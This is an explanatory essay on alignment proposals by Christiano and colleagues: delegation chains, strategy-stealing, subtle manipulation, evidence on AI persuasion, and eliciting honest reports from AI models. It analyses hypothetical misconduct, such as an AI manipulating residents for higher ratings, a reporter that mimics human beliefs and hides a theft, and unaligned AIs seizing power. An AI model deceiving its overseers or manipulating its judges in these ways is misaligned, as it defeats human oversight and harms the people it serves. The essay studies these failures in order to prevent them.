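We can also imagine asking a surgeon from 1700 to approve a heart transplant. He learns that at one point the patient will have no heart and a machine will pump his blood. He could easily doubt whether the patient would be alive then, and if he treated that doubt as a warning, he would forbid an operation that could save the patient's life.

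Premise 4 is therefore false as a claim about every good future, but it is more plausible as a rule of caution. People can often approve a plan later if they wrongly refuse it, but there may be nobody left to correct a wrong approval. Caution can also harm people who can't wait, such as the woman with the brain disease.

The rule can also miss bad outcomes that involve no ambiguity. People could, for example, live in a pleasant park, well fed and cheerful, but be unable to leave it or decide anything important. They would clearly be alive and healthy, and might well be happy, so no ambiguity would warn anyone, and the problem would go unnoticed unless somebody asked whether they could leave.

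The rule is most reasonable over short periods. A good plan for the next day would very rarely leave anyone unsure whether their neighbours were alive, but a good plan for the next two centuries might well do so. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest that a person should judge only what happens to them over about 24 hours, and leave the stranger changes to be judged by the people who are there when they happen.

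## Leaving the hard questions to future people

A woman who judges only the next 24 hours can tell whether she will eat tomorrow, but not whether something her AI does tonight will turn out well in two hundred years. Christiano and colleagues give a rough sketch of why her narrow answers might still be enough, and leave the details for later work. In their proposal, she chooses a delegate, usually herself a day later, who then chooses another. After a great many such choices, some delegate should know enough to judge the distant results.

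### The locked door

Suppose Ruth's AI has to decide tonight whether to lock her front door. It predicts what will happen either way, which gives two possible Ruths of tomorrow. Tonight's Ruth can watch predicted footage of both and ask narrow questions about them, including whether they really are as they appear. She learns that she will get fed if the AI locks the door and miss a meal if it doesn't, so she picks the Ruth whose door is locked. She bases this choice on what has happened to each future Ruth and which one she would rather trust with the next decision, without trying to work out the long-term effects of locking the door.

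The whole procedure has four steps:

1. From all the people in all the futures the AI is considering, Ruth picks the one whose decisions she would trust most. Call this person *H*₁.
2. *H*₁ picks *H*₂ from the same set of futures, again by asking narrow questions.
3. *H*₂ picks *H*₃, and so on for a very long time, until the chain reaches a last delegate.
4. The AI predicts how much the last delegate would like each action it could take tonight, and takes the one she would like best.

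Only Ruth actually makes a choice. *H*₁ doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to predict whom *H*₁ would pick, and then whom each later person would pick. It works through the whole chain before it touches the door.

Leaving the hard questions to future people turns a value judgement into a prediction. The AI has to answer "What would this person say about this future?" instead of "How good is this future?", which is far from narrow. The prediction question has a definite answer even if nobody yet knows whether the person would be right.

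Ruth will usually pick a near-future version of herself, because she trusts people who are similar to her. She might pick someone else if she is about to die or thinks another person would choose more wisely. Two AIs might help her by debating which candidate deserves her trust, each backing up its claims with narrow answers about what will happen. Christiano and colleagues expect that a firm or a group of friends could use much the same procedure. In practice each delegate would also say how much she likes the world she sees, instead of leaving that judgment entirely to the last delegate.

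The AI can see that it should keep the last delegate's options open without knowing her opinions in detail. Suppose it could clear a forest to make room for solar panels, but the forest is full of strange creatures and nobody knows whether they matter morally. The AI thinks the last delegate is equally likely to decide either way. If it clears the forest, she will score that action 1 if she thinks the creatures didn't matter and 0 if she thinks they did, so the expected score is 0.5. If it leaves the forest alone, she can still decide for herself, and will score that 0.9 in both cases because the panels came late. The AI therefore leaves the forest alone. It would clear the forest only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that she would think the creatures don't matter.

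### Real people instead of ideal ones

The procedure belongs to a family of ideas called indirect normativity. The EA Forum's reference entry *Indirect normativity* defines this as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Its reading list includes Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and a 2013 essay by Yudkowsky. The term predates the book, since Christiano had already credited it to Bostrom in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012).

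Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a simple version as a formula. The utility of a world *w* is how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection, and a powerful AI should take the action with the highest expected utility. I only have to describe the reflection, so I don't need to write down my values, which I couldn't do.

In 2012, Christiano tried to describe it precisely enough for a computer program, which would output the utility if someone ran it for an extremely long time. He didn't think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. But as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

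He later gave two reasons for wanting a different approach. An AI that was good at gaining power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. The people in the definition were also hypothetical and lived in conditions unlike anyone's real life, so they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. The delegates in the newer procedure are meant to be people living in the real world, with an AI to defend them. The AI has to make some fairly easy predictions about them, and the predictions about power and resources that any power-seeking AI would need to make anyway.

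Leaving the hard questions to future people gives the AI easier questions to answer, but Ruth and her delegates have to think in a world that may contain other powerful AIs, which could rob them while they reflect. A hypothetical thinker would be safe from this and could reflect for as long as the definition allows.

### What has to go right

Christiano and colleagues assume that people are fairly easy to keep safe, even while the AI gains influence and keeps options open. They also state three other assumptions. People must be content with AIs that mostly leave future people to work out what is good, and meanwhile do the basics according to present moral views. The AI must be able to reason about what people want and will say at least as well as Christiano and colleagues do in their report. The people must be basically reasonable and able to follow the same kind of reasoning.

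The assumption about the AI's reasoning looks the least demanding, since the same AI is supposed to outwit sophisticated thieves. The assumption about waiting is harder to accept than it sounds. A plantation owner in 1750 who told his AI to do the basics according to the moral views of his time would have kept people enslaved while his descendants thought things over. If the AI could predict that the last delegate would condemn slavery, the procedure would let it act on that judgment immediately, but nobody is relying on it to predict that far ahead. The procedure also starts with whoever has the AI, so the плантation owner would pick the first delegate, and the people he enslaved would get no say unless he or someone he chose gave them one.

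Leaving hard questions to future people is safest when little harm is happening in the meantime, or at least little harm that present moral views overlook. We can't be sure that this is true now.

### Chance, regret and conditional questions

Christiano and colleagues admit that several parts of the procedure don't yet work. One difficulty is that locking the door could lead to many possible Ruths of tomorrow, some more likely than others, so at each step people have to choose between ranges of possible delegates rather than single ones. The delegates within a range may also disagree. For example, nine out of ten might score plan X at 0.6 and plan Y at 0.5, while the tenth scores X at 0 and Y at 1. Plan X would win a vote by nine to one, but plan Y has the higher average score, 0.55 against 0.54. Christiano and colleagues think such questions have answers, though not straightforward ones.

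A range of delegates can also be safer than a single favourite. If Ruth searches through a huge number of candidates for the one she trusts most, she may end up with someone unusually likely to choose badly.

Regret causes more trouble. A delegate may discover that the AI has no way to get her food tonight, and wish it had acted differently a week ago. The AI ought to use this information now, while it can still choose differently. But the delegate exists only in a future that the AI is considering. If she reports that her past was a mistake, the AI will avoid that future and she will never live in it, so she may prefer to keep quiet.

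Christiano has suggested a partial way around this. The AI would ask each delegate only what she wants to happen next. If it predicts that it couldn't give her what she wants because it gathered too few resources earlier, it can rate that future lower without asking her to condemn it. This works as long as she doesn't know how badly off she is, but fails once she becomes wise enough to see what went wrong in her past. Christiano has said it is not clear how to handle that.

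The last difficulty is that the AI has to answer conditional questions, such as "What would I say next week if you did one thing now and another later?" Christiano and colleagues don't know whether it is reasonable to ask this of an AI, but think it may be, only because any agent that makes long plans has to consider such questions at least implicitly. They make a similar point about the length of the chain. An unaligned AI that seeks power must reason about future copies of itself, which will gather resources for still later copies. Ruth's AI has to reason about a similar sequence, and the only extra work is to understand what people mean by "safe" and how they want to change.

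But an AI can seek power without predicting every possible future. It only has to predict the likely ones, while the chain might pass through a delegate who lives in a very unlikely one. Christiano would avoid this by choosing delegates who are very similar to the people who will actually exist, ideally indistinguishable from them. That makes the AI's job easier, but Ruth must then give up candidates who might be much wiser than anyone she is likely to become.

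### A thousand handovers

Even if all this worked, small errors could add up. Suppose each handover preserves what Ruth cares about with probability 0.999, independently of the others, and that lost values never return. The probability that her values survive *n* handovers is then 0.999ⁿ. With one handover a day, this falls to about 0.37 after 1,000 days, or just under three years.

| Chance that one handover preserves her values | After 1 year | After 1,000 days | After 50 years |
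|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.69 | 0.37 | About 1 in 85 million |
| 0.9999 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.99999 | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If a chain on course has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong at each handover, and a chain that has gone wrong has a 1 in 100 chance of recovering, the chain will be on course about 91 per cent of the time in the long run. The assumption that handovers are independent matters too. Suppose nine chains in ten never go wrong, and the tenth has a 1 in 100 chance of going wrong at each handover. The average risk at the first handover is still 1 in 1,000, but about 90 per cent of chains stay on course through 1,000 handovers.

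It is easy to imagine recovering from mistakes about facts, since a delegate who wants the truth may discover them, but harder to imagine recovering from mistakes about values. If Ruth came to care only about money, she would probably pick a delegate who also cared only about money, and neither of them would think anything had gone wrong.

Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life is the same kind of chain. They compare it to a bucket brigade, a line of people passing buckets of water from hand to hand. People make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and they hope these choices will eventually lead them to good conclusions. With the AI's help, they can be just as cautious about how they change. Christiano and colleagues say it's not at all clear that the chain leads anywhere good, but they think the question is basically the same without AI. They think that if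 future people can't work out what to do, even after many generations and with whatever tools they build, there was never much hope of an answer.

Ordinary life also suggests that 0.999 is too pessimistic. Plenty of people at seventy still care about the things that mattered to them at twenty, more than 18,000 days earlier. If each day had a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently destroying what they cared about, hardly anyone that age still would.

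This is a good reply to the worry that the procedure introduces a new danger, but it doesn't show that the procedure will go well. Ordinary lives end after about 30,000 days, and then people who grew up separately take over. A chain of delegates could run for far longer without that fresh start. When one person's values drift, people with other values usually limit the damage, whereas here the last delegate's verdict would guide a powerful AI. Drift in ordinary life is also often accidental, but an AI that looks for actions the last delegate will like may favour a chain that ends with someone easy to please. Christiano and colleagues offer a separate remedy for that kind of manipulation.

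### Keeping up with AIs that don't wait

Ruth's AI has to keep her fed, safe and free to change her mind. A rival AI that only wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would have no such duties. If that let the rival gain power faster, it might be too late for Ruth's delegates to get what they want by the time they work out what that is.

Christiano hopes that people with an equally good AI could gain influence in any way an unaligned AI could, and keep that influence until they know how to use it (paulfchristiano, 2019, *The strategy-stealing assumption*). Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and unaligned AIs control the other 1 per cent. If people divide into 99 equal groups, and each group gains influence as effectively as the AIs do, then each should end up with as much as the AIs have, and people would still have 99 per cent. Christiano credits this argument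 to Jessica Taylor.

The name comes from game theory, where you can show that in many symmetric games the second player has no guaranteed way to win, because the first player could use the same strategy. Ruth's AI would use whatever method the rival used to find its plan, and would find an equally good plan for her, without having to watch the rival and copy it. Christiano and colleagues note that their first two assumptions, that safety takes few resources and that waiting is acceptable, basically amount to this one.

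Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and thinks the most important is that people may be unable to build AIs that are both smart and aligned. Several of the others would remain even if people could build such AIs. People need food and air, so a rival that needs neither could threaten them with a plague. An agent that doesn't care whether the world survives can take risks that others can't. A minority with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half. Christiano still treats the assumption as a plausible default.

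Some readers found the list more convincing than the conclusion. One objection is that a hidden group could strike first. Once people see the attack begin, it is too late for them to decide to strike first. They could have used the same strategy earlier, but they had no reason to attack an opponent they didn't know about.

In comments on the post, Wei Dai doubted that an AI could both follow its user's wishes and keep up with its rivals. If he played chess against a superhuman AI, he would know that it was getting into better positions but could do nothing about it unless he handed all his moves to an AI of his own that aimed directly at winning. Christiano answered that users would want their AI to gain flexible influence, even if they couldn't say which resources would be useful. Delegation strengthens this answer, because Ruth doesn't have to notice tonight that some resource will matter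 in thirty years if the AI can predict that later delegates will be unhappy to lack it.

But later delegates may also be unhappy if the AI neglects or endangers Ruth, so it still has duties that the rival doesn't. Even a modest handicap could matter. If people start with 99 times the rival's resources, but the rival's resources grow by 10 per cent a year relative to theirs, the rival will catch up in about 48 years. That may be long enough for people to notice the rival and stop it, but not for them to settle what they want from the distant future.

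### Asking for more than narrow answers

People would have less need to wait if the AI could already tell them what they will eventually want. An AI that predicts people very well presumably has to model what they care about, so their values might also be latent knowledge, like the fact that the diamond is missing. People could try to elicit that knowledge, turn it into a utility function that scores every possible future, and train an AI to bring about futures with high scores. They would then not need to teach an AI their values separately, which looks harder than teaching it to predict.

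Looking for "what people value" inside an AI goes far beyond asking narrow questions, and the target is unusually vague. But partial progress would still help. If people can ask who is healthy, who has enough to eat and who is free to leave, they can rank many more futures than if they can only ask about the camera. Each further question that the AI can honestly answer may bring the ranking closer to a utility function they could use. Delegation is one attempt to reach such a function using only narrow questions and predictions of what people would say.

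But which questions the AI can answer matters more than how many. Answers to a thousand more questions about diamonds would not help Ruth decide whether the creatures in the forest matter. People may also contradict themselves when they compare whole futures, in which case the AI has no consistent set of values to report. And even if the utility function is right, training may produce an AI that pursues something else.

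Ruth may also have no opinion to elicit yet. If she has never thought about the creatures in the forest, the AI could know everything about her present mind and still not find an opinion about them. Her delegates may form one only after years of living near the forest and arguing about it. Better elicitation tonight wouldn't replace those years, but it might help Ruth choose delegates who would use them well.

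## Harms that truthful answers would not reveal

Even if Ruth's AI answers every narrow question honestly, she may not be able to find out whether things are going well. Tomorrow she may be fed and safe, but someone she talked to may have cleverly led her to a position she wouldn't really endorse. Christiano and colleagues also imagine a virus that completely changes a person's long-term values but has few noticeable short-term effects.

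They call this subtle manipulation, meaning influence on people's values or conclusions that those people would not recognize as wrong, before or after it happens. It is especially dangerous if people leave the hard questions to a chain of delegates, because anyone who can steer how Ruth's opinions develop can then steer the AI.

### Noise and clever plans

The AI may answer "by chance" about anything Ruth treats as noise, as with the machines in Bob's brain. It can therefore honestly give the same answer for real noise and for a clever plan that works for reasons she doesn't understand. She can still find out whether the people on camera are alive, but not whether something she doesn't understand is slowly changing what they will want.

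She might try a question that seems narrow, such as "Did somebody choose this advertisement to change what I want?" The truthful answer is yes for nearly every advertisement. She needs to know whether it will influence her in a way she would disapprove of, which requires a value judgement. An AI that could answer such questions would be the most direct remedy, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that the methods they explore could produce one. They therefore look for a remedy that doesn't require the AI to tell people anything about subtle manipulation.

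### One advertisement in ten thousand

In the main example, a brilliant marketer who cares only about paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement, and Ruth watches it. Five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends her time making them. She can review her reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. If the AI judges outcomes by her later conclusions, it will count this as a great success and have no reason to warn her about the advertisement.

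The proposed remedy assumes that manipulation is rare unless someone selects for it. Before Ruth watches anything, she has no strong preference among the advertisements she might see, because she doesn't know how any of them would affect her values. Each would lead to a different later Ruth, and nearly all of these later Ruths would think a future full of paperclips was pretty bad. The AI should therefore consult all of them, not just the one who saw the advertisement the marketer chose.

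Suppose there are 10,000 possible advertisements. One makes her rate the paperclip future 1, and the other 9,999 leave her rating at 0.1. The average is

(1 × 1 + 9,999 × 0.1) / 10,000 = 0.10009,

or about 0.10. If she would rate an ordinary future 0.6 whichever advertisement she saw, the AI will choose the ordinary future. At least 5,556 of the 10,000 advertisements would have to work as well as the marketer's before the paperclip future came out ahead. Nobody has to understand how the advertisement works, or even know that Ruth was at risk.

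Christiano and colleagues call this their current best guess, and expect a formal version to raise many complications. One problem is that good ideas can also be rare. For example, a reader in 1750 might come across any of 10,000 pamphlets, only one of which would convince him that slavery is wrong. Averaging would give that conclusion almost no weight, just as it gives almost no weight to the love of paperclips.

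The two cases might differ in the long run. If slavery really is wrong, a reader who misses the pamphlet may reach the same conclusion later through a conversation, another book or his own reflection, so after enough years he may hold it in most of his possible futures. Ruth would be unlikely to come to love paperclips without one particular advertisement. That is a reason to average over people who have had a long time to think. But it assumes that good conclusions are easier to reach by many routes than bad ones, and plenty of bad conclusions, such as contempt for foreigners, have arisen independently all over the world.

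Averaging also doesn't remove an influence present in every future. If each of the 10,000 advertisements makes Ruth slightly greedier, the average Ruth will be slightly greedier too.

### How an AI changes minds today

The best recent evidence on whether AI can change people's minds generally, or only in rare and carefully chosen cases, comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, each person rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics.

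| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift towards the position, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research on issues they chose | 8.3 points |
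| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two further sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
| AI | Instructions to persuade by giving information | About 13 points |

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and people who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

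The AI had an advantage on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 groups of people compared. If half of Ruth's possible futures included a conversation that moved her by 13 points, and the other half included nothing similar, her average opinion right afterwards would move by 6.5 points. A company whose AI talked to nearly everyone could therefore move the average itself, so averaging protects Ruth much less from a very common chatbot than from an unusual advertisement.

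But Ruth could protect herself from much of this by asking narrow questions. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people whether they were talking to a human or an AI, but an honest AI could have told them if asked. It could also have told them which claims were false. People were very bad at noticing this themselves. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so correcting the false ones would still leave Ruth open to a one-sided selection of true ones.

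The AI seems to have persuaded people by ordinary means. It wrote about 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and likewise identifies factual detail as a main source of AI's persuasive power. Those experiments give mixed evidence on tailoring messages to individuals. One group found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects. So it isn't clear how much a marketer would currently gain by choosing an advertisement specifically for Ruth.

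The paperclip advertisement's effect is also supposed to start out too small to notice and then grow for years, whereas the effects in the experiments shrank. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A follow-up after about four and a half months found no remaining effect on donations. But most people who use AI talk to it more than once, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase these effects.

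The experiments are good evidence that AI can change people's positions through open argument, at least for a while. They are much weaker evidence about subtle manipulation, because they measured opinions on policy rather than basic values, and because people don't necessarily regret a change of opinion. Someone who changes her mind after learning thirty true facts may simply be better informed. The researchers also didn't ask the AI to look for hidden weaknesses in anyone's values. The AI relied on facts when told to persuade by giving information, but this is little evidence of what a stronger system might find if it looked for those weaknesses.

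### When the exception is right

Averaging can also go wrong when nobody is trying to manipulate anyone. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people are adapted to breathing a certain mixture of gases at a certain pressure. If the mixture changes slightly, people have no obvious problems at first, but they go mad so gradually that someone watching from outside can't tell that anything has gone wrong.

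Suppose an AI considers 100 possible atmospheres and only one of them keeps people sane. Ruth will rate a certain plan 0.9 in that atmosphere and 0.2 in the other 99. The average is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.21, so the AI will reject a plan that the only sane Ruth thinks is excellent. The AI should trust the unusual Ruth here, although it should have ignored her in the advertising example, and it can't tell the two cases apart from the ratings alone.

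Christiano and colleagues would therefore treat the average as a default that good arguments can override. One such argument is that a particular situation is the closest to the conditions people are adapted to. The AI would only have to notice that the air was strange and keep people in familiar conditions where possible, even if it didn't know why strange air drives people mad. They reject the simpler rule of trusting whatever would have happened if the AI had done nothing, because a skilled manipulator may already have arranged that outcome.

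This works well for the atmosphere, because people know what air they have always breathed and "Is this the same mixture?" is a narrow question. It can also work with averaging. If the AI has to consider all 100 atmospheres and all 10,000 advertisements, it can first set aside the 99 unfamiliar atmospheres, which removes the madness. It can then average over the advertisements Ruth might see in the familiar atmosphere, which removes most of the marketer's influence.

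What counts as familiar is much less clear when the change is social. For most of human history, people lived in small groups without writing, schools or effective medicine. A rule of staying close to those conditions would have discouraged them from learning to read. If we take the year 2020 as familiar instead, the rule would preserve advertising that people might be better off without. The AI would have to know which differences matter to human judgement, which is much harder than measuring the air.

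A manipulator can also work entirely within familiar conditions. Ten-second advertisements are ordinary, and the marketer can choose one that looks no stranger than any other. Ruth therefore can't count on familiarity to protect her from him, and she still has to rely on averaging.

Christiano and colleagues would have the AI act cautiously when it is unsure, perhaps by shielding people from some kinds of change or by agreeing with other AIs to change things slowly. They regard strange conditions as a general challenge for any society that changes quickly, rather than a problem specific to alignment. There is no intelligent opponent, so they expect fairly simple reasoning to be good enough at first, as long as people take a slow path. But people may not be able to do that if their rivals move faster.

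### Values that stop making sense

Wei Dai has a broader version of this worry that includes social changes as well as physical ones. Machine-learning systems often go wrong when conditions differ from those in their training, and people who search for inputs that fool them can usually find some. He sees no reason to expect human values to be different. He thinks people probably judge sensibly only within a small, poorly defined range of situations, and often judge badly outside it.

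To show how quickly we can leave that range, Dai imagines someone playing a computer game who discovers that the game has evolved creatures that seem to have feelings. May she switch it off? What if she saves the game first but never plans to resume it? What if identical creatures are living in another copy of the game on the same computer? Our instincts give little guidance here because they come from living with other people and animals. Leaving the game running isn't clearly safe either, since she might do far more good by using the computer for something else.

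An AI that honestly tries to help could push people into many situations in which their values fail. It could give them so much power so quickly that their moral ideas can't keep up, or offer them entertainment that some part of them can't resist. If Ruth asks for the best argument about how to live, the AI might find one that is wrong but extremely persuasive. While it tries to work out what she most wants, it may in effect be searching for such situations. It could do all this while answering every narrow question truthfully, and without anyone wanting to manipulate her.

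One reason to be less worried is that people can reason explicitly as well as react, and explicit reasoning has coped fairly well with a modern world very different from the one in which humans evolved. Another is that instinct can correct reasoning. If an elaborate theory implies that killing a large group of people would bring about a golden age, most people will feel that the theory is wrong. Dai accepts that reasoning and instinct can check each other, but points out that both can fail in the same direction. He also thinks that a defence that usually works against other people is unlikely to hold against a much more powerful search for weaknesses.

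If Dai is right, the ratings being averaged may all be unreliable. Suppose that in unfamiliar conditions, Ruth's ratings become essentially random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average over 10,000 possible Ruths would then be about 0.5 for every plan, good or bad. The AI would still pick the plan with the highest average, but the differences between the averages would be meaningless.

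This is an extreme case, and nobody has measured how quickly human judgement gets worse as conditions become strange. The worry still counts against the claim that narrow answers are enough. Christiano and colleagues may reasonably leave this problem to society as a whole, because much of it would arise without AI, but anyone deciding whether a powerful AI is safe to use has to consider the problem whatever its cause. Dai expects AI to make it worse by speeding up new technology more than it speeds up our understanding of how to live with it.

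### A manipulator the AI cannot predict

So far the AI has been able to work out what each advertisement would do to Ruth. Suppose instead that the marketer has a better AI. Dai thinks attackers would have an advantage even if the AIs were equally good. An attacker can easily test a method by checking whether the victim has adopted the values he wanted. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. Ruth could cut herself off from everyone, but then she would also stop learning from them.

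Averaging avoids part of the defender's difficulty, because nobody has to sort messages into honest and manipulative ones. But the AI has to consider what the marketer might have done differently, as well as what it might do itself. If it can't follow his calculations, it can't work through his 10,000 advertisements one by one.

Christiano and colleagues hope that more abstract reasoning could replace these calculations. If you play cards against a skilled cheat, you may be able to predict that he will win without knowing how. Similarly, Ruth's AI may be able to predict that she will end up wanting whatever the marketer wants her to want. It could then reason that if he had been selling staples, she would have ended up loving staples. Her later love of paperclips would depend on his aims and hardly at all on the merits of paperclips, so the AI could give it little weight. Christiano and colleagues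 think this is plausible but far from certain.

As with delegation, the AI also has to answer conditional questions, such as "What would Ruth have concluded if the marketer had chosen a different advertisement?" These questions are much harder to answer when someone else makes the choice by comparing his own options.

The question may not even be narrow, because it has two reasonable interpretations. If the marketer still wants to sell paperclips and only loses his first choice of advertisement, he will pick another that works nearly as well, and Ruth will rate the paperclip future close to 1. If somebody instead draws an advertisement at random, her expected rating is about 0.10. Someone who knew everything that actually happened could still be unsure which interpretation to answer.

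Ruth can remove the ambiguity by specifying a random draw from a particular list. But she then has to choose the list, and one from the paperclip company would give a very different average. Training is also harder, because nobody observes what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. Christiano and colleagues think these questions may well remain an open problem even if someone finds a way to get honest answers to narrow ones. If so, remedying subtle manipulation would require something that narrow elicitation doesn't provide.

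### Judges who are too easy to please

The AI itself might also manipulate people. Suppose it can spend a year either earning money for a town or persuading the residents to be happy with what they have. Earning money in a competitive economy is difficult, and the residents would rate the result 0.7. Persuading them is easier, and they would then rate their situation 0.95. An AI that tries to get the highest rating from the residents afterwards will choose to persuade them.

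Christiano and colleagues propose to prevent this by separating the judge from the world she judges. A person from a different possible future would watch the predicted footage of the town, ask narrow questions about it and rate the plan. She has not heard the AI's persuasion, so she might give the first plan 0.7 and the second only 0.3. Making the residents easier to please would no longer improve the score. Their idea is a special case of a 2018 proposal called decoupled reinforcement learning.

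The separation removes one reason to manipulate people, but it doesn't help the judge detect manipulation. Plan D, which slowly made a town's people content with whatever the AI provided, scored well even with people who had only watched the footage. An outside judge who still had the residents' old values might notice that they now accepted things they used to refuse, but she couldn't detect changes that wouldn't show for decades.

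The judge's preferences may also differ from those of the people she judges. Someone who loves quiet could rate a lively city poorly even though its residents freely chose to live that way. Christiano and colleagues recognise this as a serious complication but think the basic idea can probably work.

The separation also fails if the AI influences people before their possible futures divide. Suppose it talks to Ruth at breakfast, gradually convinces her that comfort matters more than freedom, and asks her to choose a plan at dinner. Every possible future Ruth will remember that breakfast, so a judge from another future will be just as biased as the one she replaces. To avoid this, Ruth would have to treat the AI's conversations with her as actions too, and have someone who had not yet heard them judge how they would affect her.

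## Whether the AI can be trained to answer honestly

Every safeguard so far depends on honest answers, and asking easy questions doesn't ensure them. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video, even when the question is simple. A narrow question makes it clear when an answer is false, but it doesn't make training favor true answers.

A person watches each video and writes down her answer as a label. Training then adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, a number that grows as its answers depart from hers. The human simulator copies the process that produced the labels, so Christiano and colleagues call it in some sense the correct way to produce them. Suppose she labels 10,000 videos and gets five wrong because glare on the glass hides an empty pedestal. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, including the five mistakes, while the direct translator reports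 the empty pedestal and gets a higher loss. If she had made no mistakes, both would have had the same loss, so the labels can never give the direct translator a lower loss than the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues worry less about mistakes in the training labels than about the fact that, even with perfect labels, a reporter that predicts what a person would say scores as well as one that answers honestly. To limit mistakes, they would penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is better. They would also train a second AI to point out how the person might be wrong, so that she can skip doubtful videos, and would recheck or discard the few labels that most affect the reporter's behaviour. They think that with realistic levels of care and paranoia, people could get the error rate below one in a billion, low enough to collect a billion labels without a mistake.

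### Labels from someone who knows more

One way to distinguish an honest reporter from one that imitates the person watching is to train on cases that would fool that person, labelled by somebody who knows what really happened. For example, an operator could run the vault, try to deceive an observer, and then label the video herself. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator builds her plan around flaw 9. The observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, sees that nobody has used them, and concludes that the picture is genuine. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong.

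But a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer, who checks all 100 flaws, answers correctly. It would still miss an attack that uses a property of transistors unknown to physics, because even that observer wouldn't know about the property.

People could try to learn such facts first, with AI assistants doing the science and explaining the results. Christiano and colleagues describe how this could fail even if the assistants are honest and good at the work. Producing explanations that people can follow may take far more computation than training the predictor through gradient descent. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. If people had enough computation for only some of the explanations, they might end up with a reporter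 that simulates the best-informed person they could produce with that computation.

A more speculative proposal, imitative generalisation, is to skip the explanations and search for the change to people's own picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. People would then use the new picture to label the videos. But the best picture for prediction might not contain diamonds, in which case people could predict very well what the camera would show but would no longer know how to say where the diamond was.

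### A world without diamonds

In an ontology mismatch, the AI's model divides up the world differently from the way people do, so their words have no obvious counterpart in it. Christiano and colleagues work through an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

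In this imagined world, people can see only the number of living cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, not the individual cells. They notice patterns in the counts and name the things that seem to cause them. A "D" adds five to the count and moves diagonally, while an "E" adds thirteen and moves in a straight line. The predictor, which does not represent Ds or Es, considers possible histories of all the cells, rules out those that conflict with the counts so far, and uses the rest to predict the next counts.

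"Is there a D here at step 30?" is a narrow question for these people. To answer it, the direct translator has to know which arrangement of cells they have been calling a D. It then adds up the probabilities of all the histories that contain that arrangement in the right place at step 30. The human simulator works out which counts the people would see and which objects they would infer from those counts. If some other arrangement produced the same counts, the human simulator would call it a D and the direct translator wouldn't.

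Translating takes more storage and computation as the objects get bigger. A D made of five cells is easy to describe, but if it had a million cells, the translator would have to store and check every cell. The rule people use, that a D moves diagonally, would hardly get any longer. The human simulator can therefore be both simpler and faster than the honest reporter.

Christiano and colleagues don't expect real mismatches to be this tidy. They worry most about computations that people wouldn't recognise as concepts. In 2021 they noted that large language models already contained much that nobody could interpret.

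People might recognise the right translation if they saw it. If aliens simulating our universe gave us their code and a way to watch it run, we might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years, even if discovering the code ourselves would have taken tens of thousands. But nobody has described how people would tell the right match from one that has only fitted so far. If every thief in the training videos bumps the pedestal, a reporter could learn to say "the diamond is gone" whenever the pedestal has moved. It would pass every test without simulating anyone, but it would miss a theft in which the pedestal stayed still.

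### Making the wrong reporter more expensive

Labels may never separate the two reporters, so training could also penalise some feature of how a reporter works. Christiano and colleagues considered five such penalties. For each, they found a plausible reason it might favour the direct translator, but also a way around the penalty.

| What training penalises | Why the direct translator might win | How a bad reporter might win anyway |
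|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs only a dictionary, while a human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason | If the predictor is big enough, the dictionary becomes longer than the model |
| Computation time | It can look up what the predictor has already worked out | Searching a predictor with ten trillion parts may take longer than simulating a person |
| Waiting for late steps in the predictor's computation | It can find the diamond before the predictor has finished the video | The predictor may settle what people will believe before it settles what happens |
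| Working with many different predictors | A dictionary fits only one predictor | A human simulator can check which predictor it has, and output nonsense with any other |
| Answers that don't fit together | True answers fit together without extra work | A bad reporter can start from what a person would say and adjust it to pass the checks |

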